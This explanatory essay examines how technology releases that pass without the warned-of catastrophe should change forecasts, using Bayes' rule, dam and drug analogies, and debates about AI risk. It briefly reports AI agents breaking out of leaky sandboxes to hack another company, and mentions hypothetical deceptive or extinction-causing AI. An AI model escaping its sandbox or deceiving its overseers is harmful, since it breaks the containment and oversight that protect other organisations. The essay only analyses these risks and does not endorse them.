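# When Harmless Milestones Count as Evidence Against a Predicted Catastrophe

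## What is the dispute about harmless milestones?

Some technologies are released in a series of increasingly powerful versions, amid warnings that a later version will cause a catastrophe. Whenever a version arrives without causing one, people disagree about what this shows. Critics of the warning argue that the same people raised the alarm about the last three versions and nothing happened, so their alarm about the next one deserves little attention. Defenders argue that the dangerous version is still to come, and that three safe versions are weak evidence about it. The same dispute has arisen over weapons deliveries to Ukraine and the mental health of ageing presidents. In artificial intelligence (AI), it has recurred with successive models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced a text generator called GPT-2.

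A *risk trajectory* is a sequence of increasingly powerful versions of a technology that someone predicts will end in catastrophe if it continues. A *milestone* is an identifiable step on that trajectory, such as a new model, a higher dose or a wider deployment. A *direction-of-travel argument* infers later danger from the direction of a trend, without waiting for harm to occur. The political scientist John Mueller collects old examples of such arguments. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) quotes the historian Arnold Toynbee, who observed after 1945 that "war has been following war in an ascending order of intensity" and concluded that the Second World War was not the climax. Toynbee was writing about wars rather than technology, but he too inferred later danger from a trend.

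A *harmless milestone* is one that the technology reached without the catastrophe somebody had warned of, so whether a milestone counts as harmless depends on the warning. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was untroubled by this and similar incidents. He blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run such agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable." The models behind those agents were harmless milestones if the warning was of human extinction, but not if it was that agents would break into other companies' systems.

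### The critics and the doctor

Some opponents of the technology also make the critics' inference. Pull the Plug, a campaign against AI's harms, published a version of it in October 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, saying that AI might wipe out humanity. In that piece, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) reviewed earlier alarms about vanishing jobs, imminent "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and wrote that "none of that has come to pass." Jones suspects that companies sound frightened of their products to advertise how powerful they are, and would rather the public worried about everyday harms such as copyright theft. Mueller's list of failed alarms is longer and mostly about war. It includes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a third world war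 and that nothing could prevent it.

Scott Alexander's 2024 post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers inferences of this kind with an imagined doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor concedes that 100 mg was safe but advises against going higher. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient jeers that the doctor has been wrong three times and is plainly a fraud, then takes 1,000 mg and dies.

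Alexander argues that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction when the thing does not happen now. If a danger lies at some unknown point ahead, a sensible person warns before anyone reaches it, and so will usually warn too early, perhaps several times. A good adviser and a crank would therefore both leave a record of early warnings. If that record counted as a refutation, the same argument would count against every warning, including the correct ones. Alexander would be surprised if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists, so he sees the only open question as when it will be able to, and he thinks it is worth checking at each step whether it can yet.

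He also gives a case where the argument fails. A woman called Penny Panic announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish elections if they win, and she repeats the prediction even after they win and don't do it. In Alexander's view, Penny can't use the doctor's defence, because a dictatorship doesn't become more likely with each election until it has to come. With a drug, the chance of poisoning does rise with the dose, and even water is toxic in sufficient quantity. The doctor's defence works only if the danger grows along the trajectory and must arrive at some point on it.

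Several of his readers thought he had assumed that condition without arguing for it. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one asked how high a dose the patient would have to survive, and how many times, before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. Another complained that some of the examples assume the very thing in dispute. The complaint has some force, because Alexander chose how the drug example ends. If the patient took 1,000 mg and then 5,000 mg without harm, the doctor would begin to sound like someone who can't learn. Alexander's wording also shifts slightly between cases. He writes that a drug has to be toxic at some dose, but that AI has to be *powerful* at some level of advance. Few of the critics would deny that AI has to become powerful at some point, but they doubt that powerful AI would be catastrophic, and the toxicity of drugs can't show that it would be.

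The critics' case also has a gap. When a reader in the same thread asked which prediction about AI danger had turned out false, preferably with a link, a sceptic of Alexander's essay admitted to having no idea where to find one. Another reader suggested that critics were rounding off "AI is worrying at some point" to "AI is worrying now". A year without a catastrophe counts more strongly against the second claim than the first.

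### Four claims inside one warning

A single warning can contain at least four claims:

- Catastrophe will happen at this milestone.
- Catastrophe will happen later if the trend continues.
- A particular mechanism will produce the harm.
- The person giving the warning is reliable.

Suppose an engineer tells the owners of a new dam not to let the reservoir rise to 30 metres. She says water will seep under the foundation and wash away the soil, and the dam will fail. Even if it survives 30 metres, she says, it will fail at a greater depth. The owners fill the reservoir to 30 metres, and the dam holds.

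Her claim about 30 metres is now false. The dam's survival is weak evidence at most against her claim about greater depths, since a dam can hold at 30 metres and fail at 40. On its own, it is also hardly any evidence about seepage, which the owners would have to check by reading the gauges under the foundation. Dry ground would be evidence against her explanation, while muddy water would mean that the process she described is under way and the dam is standing in spite of it. She loses some credibility because she said the dam *would* fail. She would lose much less if she had said it might, and in either case her employers should weigh this one forecast against the rest of her career.

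Either side can easily substitute one of these claims for another. The owners may treat the failure of the 30-metre claim as a result about 40 metres. The engineer's friends may point out that nobody has tested 40 metres, while ignoring what she said about 30.

Alexander's patient makes the same mistake as the owners, but about a claim the doctor never made. The doctor said that nobody knew whether 100 mg was safe, and the patient took this to mean that 100 mg would be fatal. Morgenthau, by contrast, did say that the war was coming and that nobody could stop it, so Mueller is entitled to hold him to that prediction.

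### Bayes's rule in odds form

We need a rule for revising beliefs to work out how much a quiet outcome counts against each claim. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, meaning a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing.

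The rule says:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of the claim before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Alexander's doctor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the patient is sensitive to the drug, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A small test dose causes a rash in 60 percent of sensitive patients and 5 percent of others. If the patient gets a rash, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so the doctor should now put the probability of sensitivity at 75 percent.

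A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation has no bearing on it, however dramatic. The rash is evidence of sensitivity because it is twelve times as common among sensitive patients as among others. Knowing only that sensitive patients often get rashes would not be enough to show this.

The rule also separates a person's starting opinion from the likelihood ratio, which people in a dispute often confuse. Two doctors may begin with very different opinions about the patient and still agree on the ratio, because they can look up how often each kind of patient gets a rash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such agreement comes easily when there is an objective probability, a known frequency, or a claim that logically entails the observation. These are rarely available for a new technology. For example,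 nobody has data on how often civilisations survive the fourth version of a technology. The two sides of the AI dispute therefore often disagree about the ratio as well as in their starting opinions.

The denominator of the ratio for a harmless milestone is the probability of a quiet outcome if the claim is false, which is close to 1 where the technology poses no such danger. Most of the argument is therefore about the numerator, the probability that this particular milestone would pass quietly if the claim were true. For the engineer's claim that the dam would fail at 30 metres, that probability is zero, so the odds of the claim drop to zero. For her claim about greater depths, it might be close to 1, in which case the odds barely change.

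### Why silence has to count for something

If no rash had appeared in the doctor's test, the likelihood ratio would have been 40 divided by 95, or about 0.42. The odds of sensitivity would have fallen from 1:4 to about 2:19, and the probability from 20 percent to 9.5 percent.

Before giving the test dose, the doctor should expect a rash in 16 percent of such cases. A rash would raise the doctor's belief from 20 percent to 75 percent, and no rash would lower it to 9.5 percent. Weighted by how often each happens, the two results average to the 20 percent the doctor started with. The belief a person expects to hold after looking must equal, on average, the belief held before, a principle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). So if an event would raise someone's confidence in a claim, the absence of the event must lower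 that confidence. A post at Econlib gives the everyday example that failing to notice a friend in a room is some evidence that the friend isn't there.

That evidence can be very weak. Suppose the test dose is so small that it causes a seizure in 2 percent of sensitive patients and in nobody else. A seizure would show that the patient is sensitive, but the absence of one would lower the doctor's estimate of that chance only from 20 percent to 19.7. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes how a small chance of strong evidence one way balances a large chance of weak evidence the other way. People who warn of a catastrophe on a risk trajectory often see it like this. The disaster would be overwhelming evidence, but its absence on any one occasion is only weak evidence, because they expected it anyway.

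Mueller thinks that arrangement is too easy on forecasters. He jokes that people who now forecast a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade will be able to claim in ten years that they were "90 percent right." He is correct that survival would do little to discredit them, since they said it was more likely than extinction. But it would still be some evidence for a forecast of nearly zero over theirs.

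The rule forbids treating every possible outcome as support for a belief. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches dissemble. They likewise found the accused guilty whether she was afraid or calm in prison. Anyone who watched a single trial saw only part of this reasoning and might have found it plausible, but Spee had seen enough trials to know that the judges drew the same conclusion from opposite evidence.

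Defenders of a warning break the rule if they say that a safe 250 mg dose is no evidence about the drug, knowing they would have treated a death at that dose as proof. Critics break it if they count each release without an incident against the warnings, then give no weight to an incident when one occurs. LeCun's view of the Hugging Face hack need not break the rule. If bad sandboxes lead to such break-ins whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, the incident's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and he can consistently keep the same opinion. By the same reasoning, a month in which sound sandboxes contained every agent should not reassure him either.

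## How far should one harmless milestone move a forecast?

The answer depends on how likely harm was at that milestone. The *hazard* of a step is the probability of catastrophe there, given that the earlier steps were safe. Compare a theory on which every milestone has the same hazard, h, with a rival on which the hazard is always zero. If the first theory is true, the next milestone will pass safely with probability 1 − h. If the rival is true, it is certain to pass safely. The likelihood ratio for one harmless milestone is therefore 1 − h, and each further one multiplies the odds by 1 − h again:

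odds on the theory after n harmless milestones = prior odds × (1 − h)^n

The table assumes a constant hazard and a person who starts at even odds (50 percent). If the hazard changes from step to step, each milestone multiplies the odds by its own value of 1 − h.

| Hazard at each milestone | Belief in the theory after three harmless milestones | Harmless milestones needed to bring belief below 10% |
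|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 109 |
| 10% | 42% | 21 |
| 50% | 11% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 |

The 48.5 percent in the first row comes from Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten. Some commentators had argued that the United States could escalate freely in Ukraine, since Russia had not started a world war over HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles or F-16 jets. Alexander compared the theory that each new weapon brings a 2 percent chance of Vladimir Putin launching a tactical nuclear weapon with the theory that there is no such chance. After three deliveries without a launch, someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

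Alexander chose 2 percent as an illustration and claims no knowledge of Ukraine. Someone who had said that the F-16s would almost certainly bring nuclear war belongs in the bottom row, where three deliveries without nuclear war nearly rule out the theory. The more likely a forecaster said harm was at a given step, the more a harmless outcome at that step counts against the forecast.

Most warnings don't state a probability, so critics and defenders can each assume one that suits them. Critics tend to assume that an alarmed forecaster thought disaster likely, but a 2 percent chance of nuclear war is reason enough for alarm. If the risk stayed at 2 percent per delivery, 35 deliveries would more likely than not include a launch. Defenders can settle on 2 percent after the delivery has gone well. If forecasters wrote down the probability beforehand, neither side could choose it afterward.

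The rival theory can also include some risk. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), Alexander imagines someone who gives equal odds to two views of how often laboratory accidents cause pandemics, a 33 percent chance per decade and a 10 percent chance. That person's forecast for the next decade is about 21 percent. A decade without such a pandemic has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 divided by 0.90, or 0.74, and lowers the forecast to about 20 percent. A decade with one raises it to 27.5 percent. The quiet decade changes the forecast little because it was the more likely result under both views. Alexander tentatively concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5 percent should probably ban it at 20 percent too, whether or not a leak has just happened.

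People do not usually revise their beliefs in these proportions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. When a signal justified a probability below 60 percent, participants revised their beliefs too much, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When it justified a probability of two-thirds or more, they revised too little. The researchers found a similar pattern in betting and options markets, where prices moved too much when the result was still far off and too little as it approached.

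From even odds, one safe milestone with a 2 percent hazard should raise belief in the harmless theory to 50.5 percent, well inside the range where participants overreacted. With a 90 percent hazard, it should raise that belief to 91 percent, where they underreacted. If people react the same way to warnings about technology, they will make too much of a safe milestone after a mild warning and too little of one after a confident warning. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of signals, so the public may overrate the first safe release and underrate the twentieth.

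### Arrival and outcome

A harmless milestone shows both that the technology advanced that far and that it did no harm when it got there. Critics tend to count only the lack of harm, but the advance can matter more. Many warnings depend on the technology continuing to advance, so each sign that it is still advancing rules out one way the warning could have been false.

Suppose someone gives a 20 percent probability to the claim that a technology is heading for catastrophe, which is odds of 0.25. They think the next version has a 60 percent chance of arriving this year if the claim is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, perhaps because the likeliest way for the claim to be false is that progress stalls. Its arrival is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. They also think that, if the danger is real, this version has a 5 percent hazard. The version arrives and does no harm:

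0.25 × 1.5 × 0.95 = 0.356

Odds of 0.356 equal a probability of 26 percent, so belief in the danger has risen by six points even though nothing bad happened. The milestone's arrival counted for the claim and raised belief to 27 percent, then the safe outcome counted against it and lowered belief by one point. With an arrival ratio of 1.5, a harmless milestone lowers belief overall only if its hazard was above one-third.

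The 1.5 is open to dispute, and in many cases it should be 1. Alexander's patient was going to take the 250 mg dose whether or not the drug was toxic, so only the outcome was evidence. In the example, belief would have fallen to 19 percent if both theories had made the new version equally likely to arrive. Anyone who wants to count a milestone's arrival as evidence for the catastrophe has to explain why it was less likely in a safe world.

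### The river and the car trip

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this kind of rising worry in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), using two examples that the researcher Katja Grace suggested to him. In the first, a person boating down a river is 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall about two miles ahead. If there isn't one, they will pass a sign saying so after a mile. If there is one, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is therefore 80 percent of 10 percent, or 8 percent.

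After a mile there is no sign, and the chance of dying is now 10 percent. The river is as calm as before and the boater still expects to live, but the absence of a sign has ruled out one of the reassuring possibilities. At the start, the boater was already 80 percent sure that no sign would appear.

Grace's other example is a long car trip planned for three o'clock, with a 10 percent chance that the plan falls through. As three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, the probability of an accident that day gradually rises. It falls again during the drive because less of the journey remains. If the full trip carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the probability is 0.09 percent in the morning, 0.1 percent on setting out and roughly 0.05 percent halfway.

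Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI follow this pattern. Someone may believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will probably exist by 2070 and will then have a small chance of killing everyone. That person should grow more worried as AI improves, then less worried if AGI arrives and proves manageable. This pattern makes sense only if good evidence about the size of the danger is unavailable in advance. A boater who could hear from a mile away whether the waterfall was big or small would have no reason to let their forecast rise to 10 percent and wait to find out.

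### Why a predictable change can be rational

A person can rationally expect their own opinion to move in a particular direction. The boater has an 80 percent chance of being at 10 percent in a mile, and a 20 percent chance of seeing the sign, which would drop the chance of dying to zero. Eighty percent of 10 plus 20 percent of zero is 8, so the boater should be at 8 percent now. A current belief has to match only the average of the possible future beliefs, so a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. In Carlsmith's simplest case, a person who is 99 percent sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper, and is therefore 99 percent sure that their confidence is about to go up.

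Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, shows how common such lopsided expectations are. Yudkowsky had mocked people for updating slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions" and compared a sane person's beliefs to a random walk. Lewis replies that a forecaster who rightly gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning should expect most of the coming news to favour that candidate. A good poll might raise the forecast to 63 percent and a bad one might lower it to 54, but the good poll is more likely. A record of small steps in one direction is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is updating too slowly.

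Deadlines produce another steady drift. The probability that a head of state will die before the end of the year falls with every uneventful week, since fewer weeks remain. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a formula for this decline under a constant hazard. One of its examples is whether Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy would meet for peace talks before 2023. In the middle of 2022, forecasters put the chance of a meeting at 20 percent. By the post's formula, it should have fallen to about 11 percent by the end of September if there was no other news.

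This drift is separate from the loss of belief in the table above. Even someone who knows the hazard exactly, and so learns nothing about it from quiet years, has to lower a forecast as its deadline approaches. Quiet years should therefore lower the probability of "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030" both because less time remains and because they may be evidence that the danger is smaller than people thought. Only the second reason applies to "AI will cause a catastrophe eventually."

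Many warnings about a risk trajectory are closer to a third kind of question, whether catastrophe will come before something else, such as a halt in progress or a reliable safety method. The same post proves that forecasts of this kind can follow almost any path while neither event has happened. The probability that catastrophe comes first falls if catastrophe was the more imminent of the two events, and rises if the other event was. So the fact that neither has happened yet isn't enough to tell which way a rational person should revise the forecast.

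### How much more worried a person may expect to become

A rise in worry can be predictable, but there is a limit to how large a rise someone can expect. Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5 percent today, and thinks there is a chance q that they will one day put it at 50 percent. Those cases contribute q × 50 percent to the average of their future beliefs, and the other cases can't contribute a negative amount. The average has to be 5 percent, so q can be at most one in ten. In general, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their credence ever growing x-fold, so the chance they give to it ever doubling should be at most 50 percent.

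Grace's boater reaches the limit. The boater's estimate rises from 8 percent to 10 percent, a factor of 1.25, and 1 divided by 1.25 is 80 percent, the probability that no sign appears.

Carlsmith thinks many people's views of AI break this limit. In 2023, he imagined someone 80 percent sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". If they met such a model, they would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent; otherwise, they would put it at 10 percent. Their estimate should therefore already be 42 percent, but they say 10 percent because the future model does not yet feel real to them. They are in effect giving an 80 percent chance that their estimate will rise fivefold, when the most they could consistently give is 20 percent.

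Carlsmith reports making this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, and a 65 percent chance that the sort of AI that could cause it would exist by then. Together, these estimates imply that if he saw such AI built, he would put the risk at only about 8 percent. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

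The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of catastrophe should give themselves at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping to 99 percent. But the limit assumes that a person's current estimates are sound. Carlsmith warns against clinging to an old estimate because the change would look too big. Sometimes the old estimate was wrong, and he thinks it is best to say "oops" and change it.

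### Can a worrier escape every refutation?

In the worked example, the arrival of a new version added seven points to the worrier's belief, and its harmlessness took away one. A sceptic may object that if this happened often enough, someone could become nearly certain of disaster by watching nothing go wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none that anyone can test on earlier ones. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining each new piece of evidence after the fact.

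The arithmetic rules out part of what the sceptic fears. The worrier in the example gained from the new version's arrival only because its failure to arrive would have cost them. Had the year ended without it, their belief would have dropped from 20 percent to 14. Before the year began, they should have expected the following:

| What happens | Probability | Belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
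| The version arrives and is harmless | 43.4% | 26% |
| The version does not arrive | 56% | 14% |
| The version arrives and causes a catastrophe | 0.6% | 100% |

The three results, weighted by their probabilities, average to 20 percent. Someone who would not have lowered their forecast during a long stall in progress is not justified in raising it to 26 percent either.

The worrier also can't have been confident that the version would arrive. If they had been 90 percent sure of it, its arrival could have raised their belief from 20 percent to about 22 percent at most. People often make this mistake when they say that each new model is exactly on trend and also that each one has made them much more afraid. Carlsmith makes the same point with the river example. A boater who expected not to see the sign, but jumps to 50 percent when it doesn't appear, must have seen something more alarming than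 its absence.

His main reply to the objection is that worriers must hold reassuring evidence to the same standard as alarming evidence. He recalls overhearing one of them in 2018 offer to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", and says this is "not how it works." If finding a deceptive AI would be evidence for the danger, then a search that was likely to find deception and found none must be evidence against it.

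Some dangers may give no sign until they strike. Carlsmith accepts this, and accepts that things may look fairly fine shortly before they go badly wrong, although he expects at least some clues about AI. A theory that predicts a danger of this kind makes harmless milestones as likely as its rivals do, so the milestones leave its probability where earlier arguments had put it. Barnett and colleagues compare such a theory to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies don't rule out a plot, but nobody believes in one because there was no reason to suspect it beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they do have reasons, drawn from how AI is trained. Their case would then rest entirely on those reasons. If they dismiss good behaviour in today's systems because the danger would be invisible at this stage, they can't count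 bad behaviour as confirmation.

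## What if only part of the warning came true?

The engineer who said that the dam would fail at 30 metres relied on at least two beliefs. Her *core claim*, the central thesis of the warning, was that the dam stands on soil that deep enough water will wash away. Her *auxiliary assumption*, a further premise that she needed to turn the thesis into a prediction about a particular depth, was that 30 metres is deep enough. Dated warnings about technology usually rest on several auxiliary assumptions: that this version is strong enough to do the harm, that somebody will misuse it, and that nobody will stop them. If the harm doesn't come, some of the beliefs behind the warning may be wrong and others right, and the absence of harm alone doesn't show which.

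Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can refute only a whole group of hypotheses, never one on its own. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light should travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Newton's system therefore contained a mistake, but it could have been in his account of how water pulls on the projectiles rather than in the idea that light consists of projectiles. Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory is less like a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, than like a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to work from symptoms of the whole body.

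### Dividing the blame

Bayes' rule can show how much confidence each belief should lose, though not which one is false. Suppose the engineer gives her core claim a 40 percent probability and the assumption about 30 metres a 70 percent probability, and that the two are independent. If both are true, the dam has an 80 percent chance of failing at 30 metres. If either is false, it will stand.

Imagine 1,000 dams like this one. In 280 of them, the soil would wash away and 30 metres is enough to make it happen; 224 of these fail and 56 stand. In another 120, the soil would wash away but 30 metres is not enough, so they stand. The remaining 600 are on sound soil and also stand. Of the 776 standing dams, the core claim that the soil would wash away is true of 176, or 23 percent. The assumption that 30 metres is enough is true of 476, or 61 percent. The core claim has lost 17 percentage points and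 the assumption 9.

The result depends heavily on how sure the engineer was about the 30 metres:

| Belief that 30 metres is enough | Chance of failure before filling | Core claim after the dam stands | Belief that 30 metres is enough, after the dam stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 14% | 93% |
| 70% | 22% | 23% | 61% |
| 30% | 10% | 34% | 23% |

In the bottom row, the probability of the core claim falls only from 40 percent to 34. A doubtful auxiliary assumption limits the fall because it is a likelier explanation of why nothing happened. But the same doubt should have made the original warning weak. An engineer who thought that 30 metres probably wasn't enough should not have told the owners that the chance of failure was above 10 percent. If she told them it was 30 percent, and says after the dam holds that 30 metres was always unlikely to be enough, she is relying on the top row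 for her warning and on the bottom row to defend the core claim afterwards.

Forecasters can do this without noticing when a warning rests on several assumptions that each look safe. Suppose a disaster requires the version to be strong enough, somebody to misuse it, and nobody to stop them. If each has an independent 70 percent chance, all three will hold only 34 percent of the time. With the engineer's other figures, the chance of harm is then 11 percent, and a harmless milestone lowers the probability of the core claim only to 33 percent. A forecaster who considers the assumptions one at a time may feel confident enough to announce a date, and if it passes without harm, can plausibly blame any of the three.

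### Newton's moon

The best-known defence of blaming the auxiliary assumption comes from the history of astronomy. The moon appeared to be slowly speeding up, and astronomers called it a triumph when Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this. John Couch Adams later found an oversight in Laplace's mathematics, and once it was corrected, the same observations conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

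The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in a 1979 paper that their reaction was rational, though it looks like favouritism. He supposed that an astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 90 percent and the assumption about friction 60 percent. Adams's correction then lowers the theory's probability only to 89.7 percent, but the assumption's to 0.3 percent. If Laplace had been right, the theory's probability would have risen to 99.6 percent.

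Dorling at first suspected that the theory survived because it had started out more probable than the assumption, but in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) he found that this mattered much less than he had thought. Even if the theory starts at 60 percent and the assumption at 90, the theory falls only to 56 percent, while the assumption falls to 7. Newton's theory survived because nearly every rival theory had the same trouble with the moon. Dorling estimated that only about 2 percent of the belief a scientist gave to the rivals went to theories that could explain the speeding-up without friction or something like it.

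Harmless milestones rarely come with this protection, because the main rival to a warning of catastrophe is the view that the technology isn't dangerous, which predicts a harmless outcome with near certainty. If all of Newton's rivals had predicted the moon's motion, the probability of his theory in Dorling's example would have fallen from 90 percent to 78 percent. Dorling contrasts Newton with Karl Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as almost every competing theory had predicted, so Marx's followers had less justification than the astronomers for blaming an auxiliary assumption.

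In a passage of his 1979 paper quoted by *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, Dorling allowed people to dismiss failed predictions only under strict conditions. Two of these conditions are that the theory must start with a probability well above 50 percent and that no plausible rival can readily explain the result. A defender who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and whose critics expected nothing to happen, meets neither condition.

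### Prout's atoms

In 1815 the English doctor William Prout proposed that hydrogen is the building block of the other elements, so their atomic weights should all be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout's supporters blamed the measurements.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defended them in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). They gave Prout's hypothesis a prior probability of 90 percent and the accuracy of the measurements 60 percent. *The Duhem Problem* reports that the chlorine result lowers these to 87.8 and 7.3 percent. If the hypothesis starts at 70 percent instead, they fall to 65 and 21 percent. These figures follow if a reading of 35.83 is twice as likely when chlorine really weighs 36 and was measured poorly as when Prout is wrong.

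But according to the thesis, chemists on the Continent had always doubted Prout. By the same arithmetic, someone who began with 30 percent confidence in his hypothesis would end at 26 percent and still give the measurements a 45 percent chance of being accurate. Both camps could follow Bayes' rule and still disagree about whether to blame the hypothesis or the measurements. Hartmann (2024) recalls that Mayo called this way of reconstructing people's degrees of belief "Dorling's Homework Problem." In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) objects that it doesn't reveal which hypothesis is actually false.

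She is right that the arithmetic can show only that a chemist was reasonable to suspect the measurements, and that somebody still had to check them. Chemists did. According to *Elements and Atoms*, a history of the subject, Prout's hypothesis inspired ever more accurate measurements of atomic weights, which went against the hypothesis in its original form. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5. Yet Prout was partly right, because natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with masses close to 35 and 37 times that of hydrogen. The false assumption was that all atoms of an element weigh the same, and chemists of his time seldom thought to list it.

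The philosopher Michael Strevens offered a more general solution in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). It applies when a result shows that the core claim and the auxiliary assumption can't both be true. If c is the probability of the core claim beforehand, and a is the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the core claim is true, then:

new probability of the core claim = c × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × c)

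The formula needs no estimate of how well each rival explains the details of the result. With it, the core claim still loses less probability when the auxiliary assumption was doubtful or when the core claim itself was strong. But it gives 78 percent for Prout, where Howson and Urbach had 88, because Strevens's formula uses only the fact that the reading was not 36. Howson and Urbach also used the fact that it was close to 36, which would be something of a coincidence if Prout were wrong.

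In 2005, Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman criticised Strevens's simplification as a much stronger assumption than it looks, since an actual result usually contains more information than the fact that a prediction failed. In disputes about technology, the extra information is often that part of the warning came true.

### Muddy water under a standing dam

Suppose the gauges under the dam show muddy water, but the dam is still standing a year later. The engineer's friends will cite the muddy water, while the owners will cite the standing dam. People can have the same disagreement about a new technology that acquires a feared ability but harms nobody. We can account for both facts by making separate updates about the mechanism and the outcome.

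The engineer starts as before, with 40 percent for her core claim, 70 percent for the assumption about 30 metres and an 80 percent chance of failure if both are true. Suppose the gauges always show mud when water is washing the soil away, and otherwise show mud 10 percent of the time for harmless reasons. The chance of mud is then 73 percent if her core claim is true (70 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 30) and 10 percent if it is false. This gives a likelihood ratio of 7.3, so seeing mud raises the probability of her core claim from 40 percent to 83 percent.

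The second update depends on how likely the dam was to stand *once the mud had appeared*. If the core claim is true, the mud almost certainly means that the soil is washing away, and the dam had only a 23 percent chance of surviving. If the core claim is false, the dam was certain to survive. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.23, which lowers the probability of the core claim from 83 percent to 53 percent. The engineer should end up more worried than she was at the start, even though the dam she expected to fail is still standing. If the gauges had stayed clear, the probability of her core claim would have fallen to 17 percent.

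The second step should use the chance of survival after the mud was seen, because the mud made failure more likely and the absence of failure should therefore count for more. It is easy to use the chance from before anyone saw the mud by mistake, which was 44 percent if the core claim was true. That would leave the core claim at 68 percent, which is far too high. People who treat the arrival of a feared ability as strong confirmation of a warning often forget this. If the ability was supposed to make disaster likely, each harmless year after it arrives is stronger evidence against the warning than a harmless year before.

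The engineer might reply that she had overestimated how quickly a dam falls once the soil starts to give way. That would shift part of the blame from her core claim to the 80 percent estimate. This may be fair, but it also means she has to give a lower chance of failure for next year.

Dorling noticed that a failed prediction can raise overall belief in a theory. In his example, Marx predicts an unlikely revolution and it happens, but not on the date he gave. Dorling also cites an experiment by Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect an effect of roughly that size. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing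 factor. A partly correct prediction helps a theory this much only if the correct part would have been surprising were the theory false.

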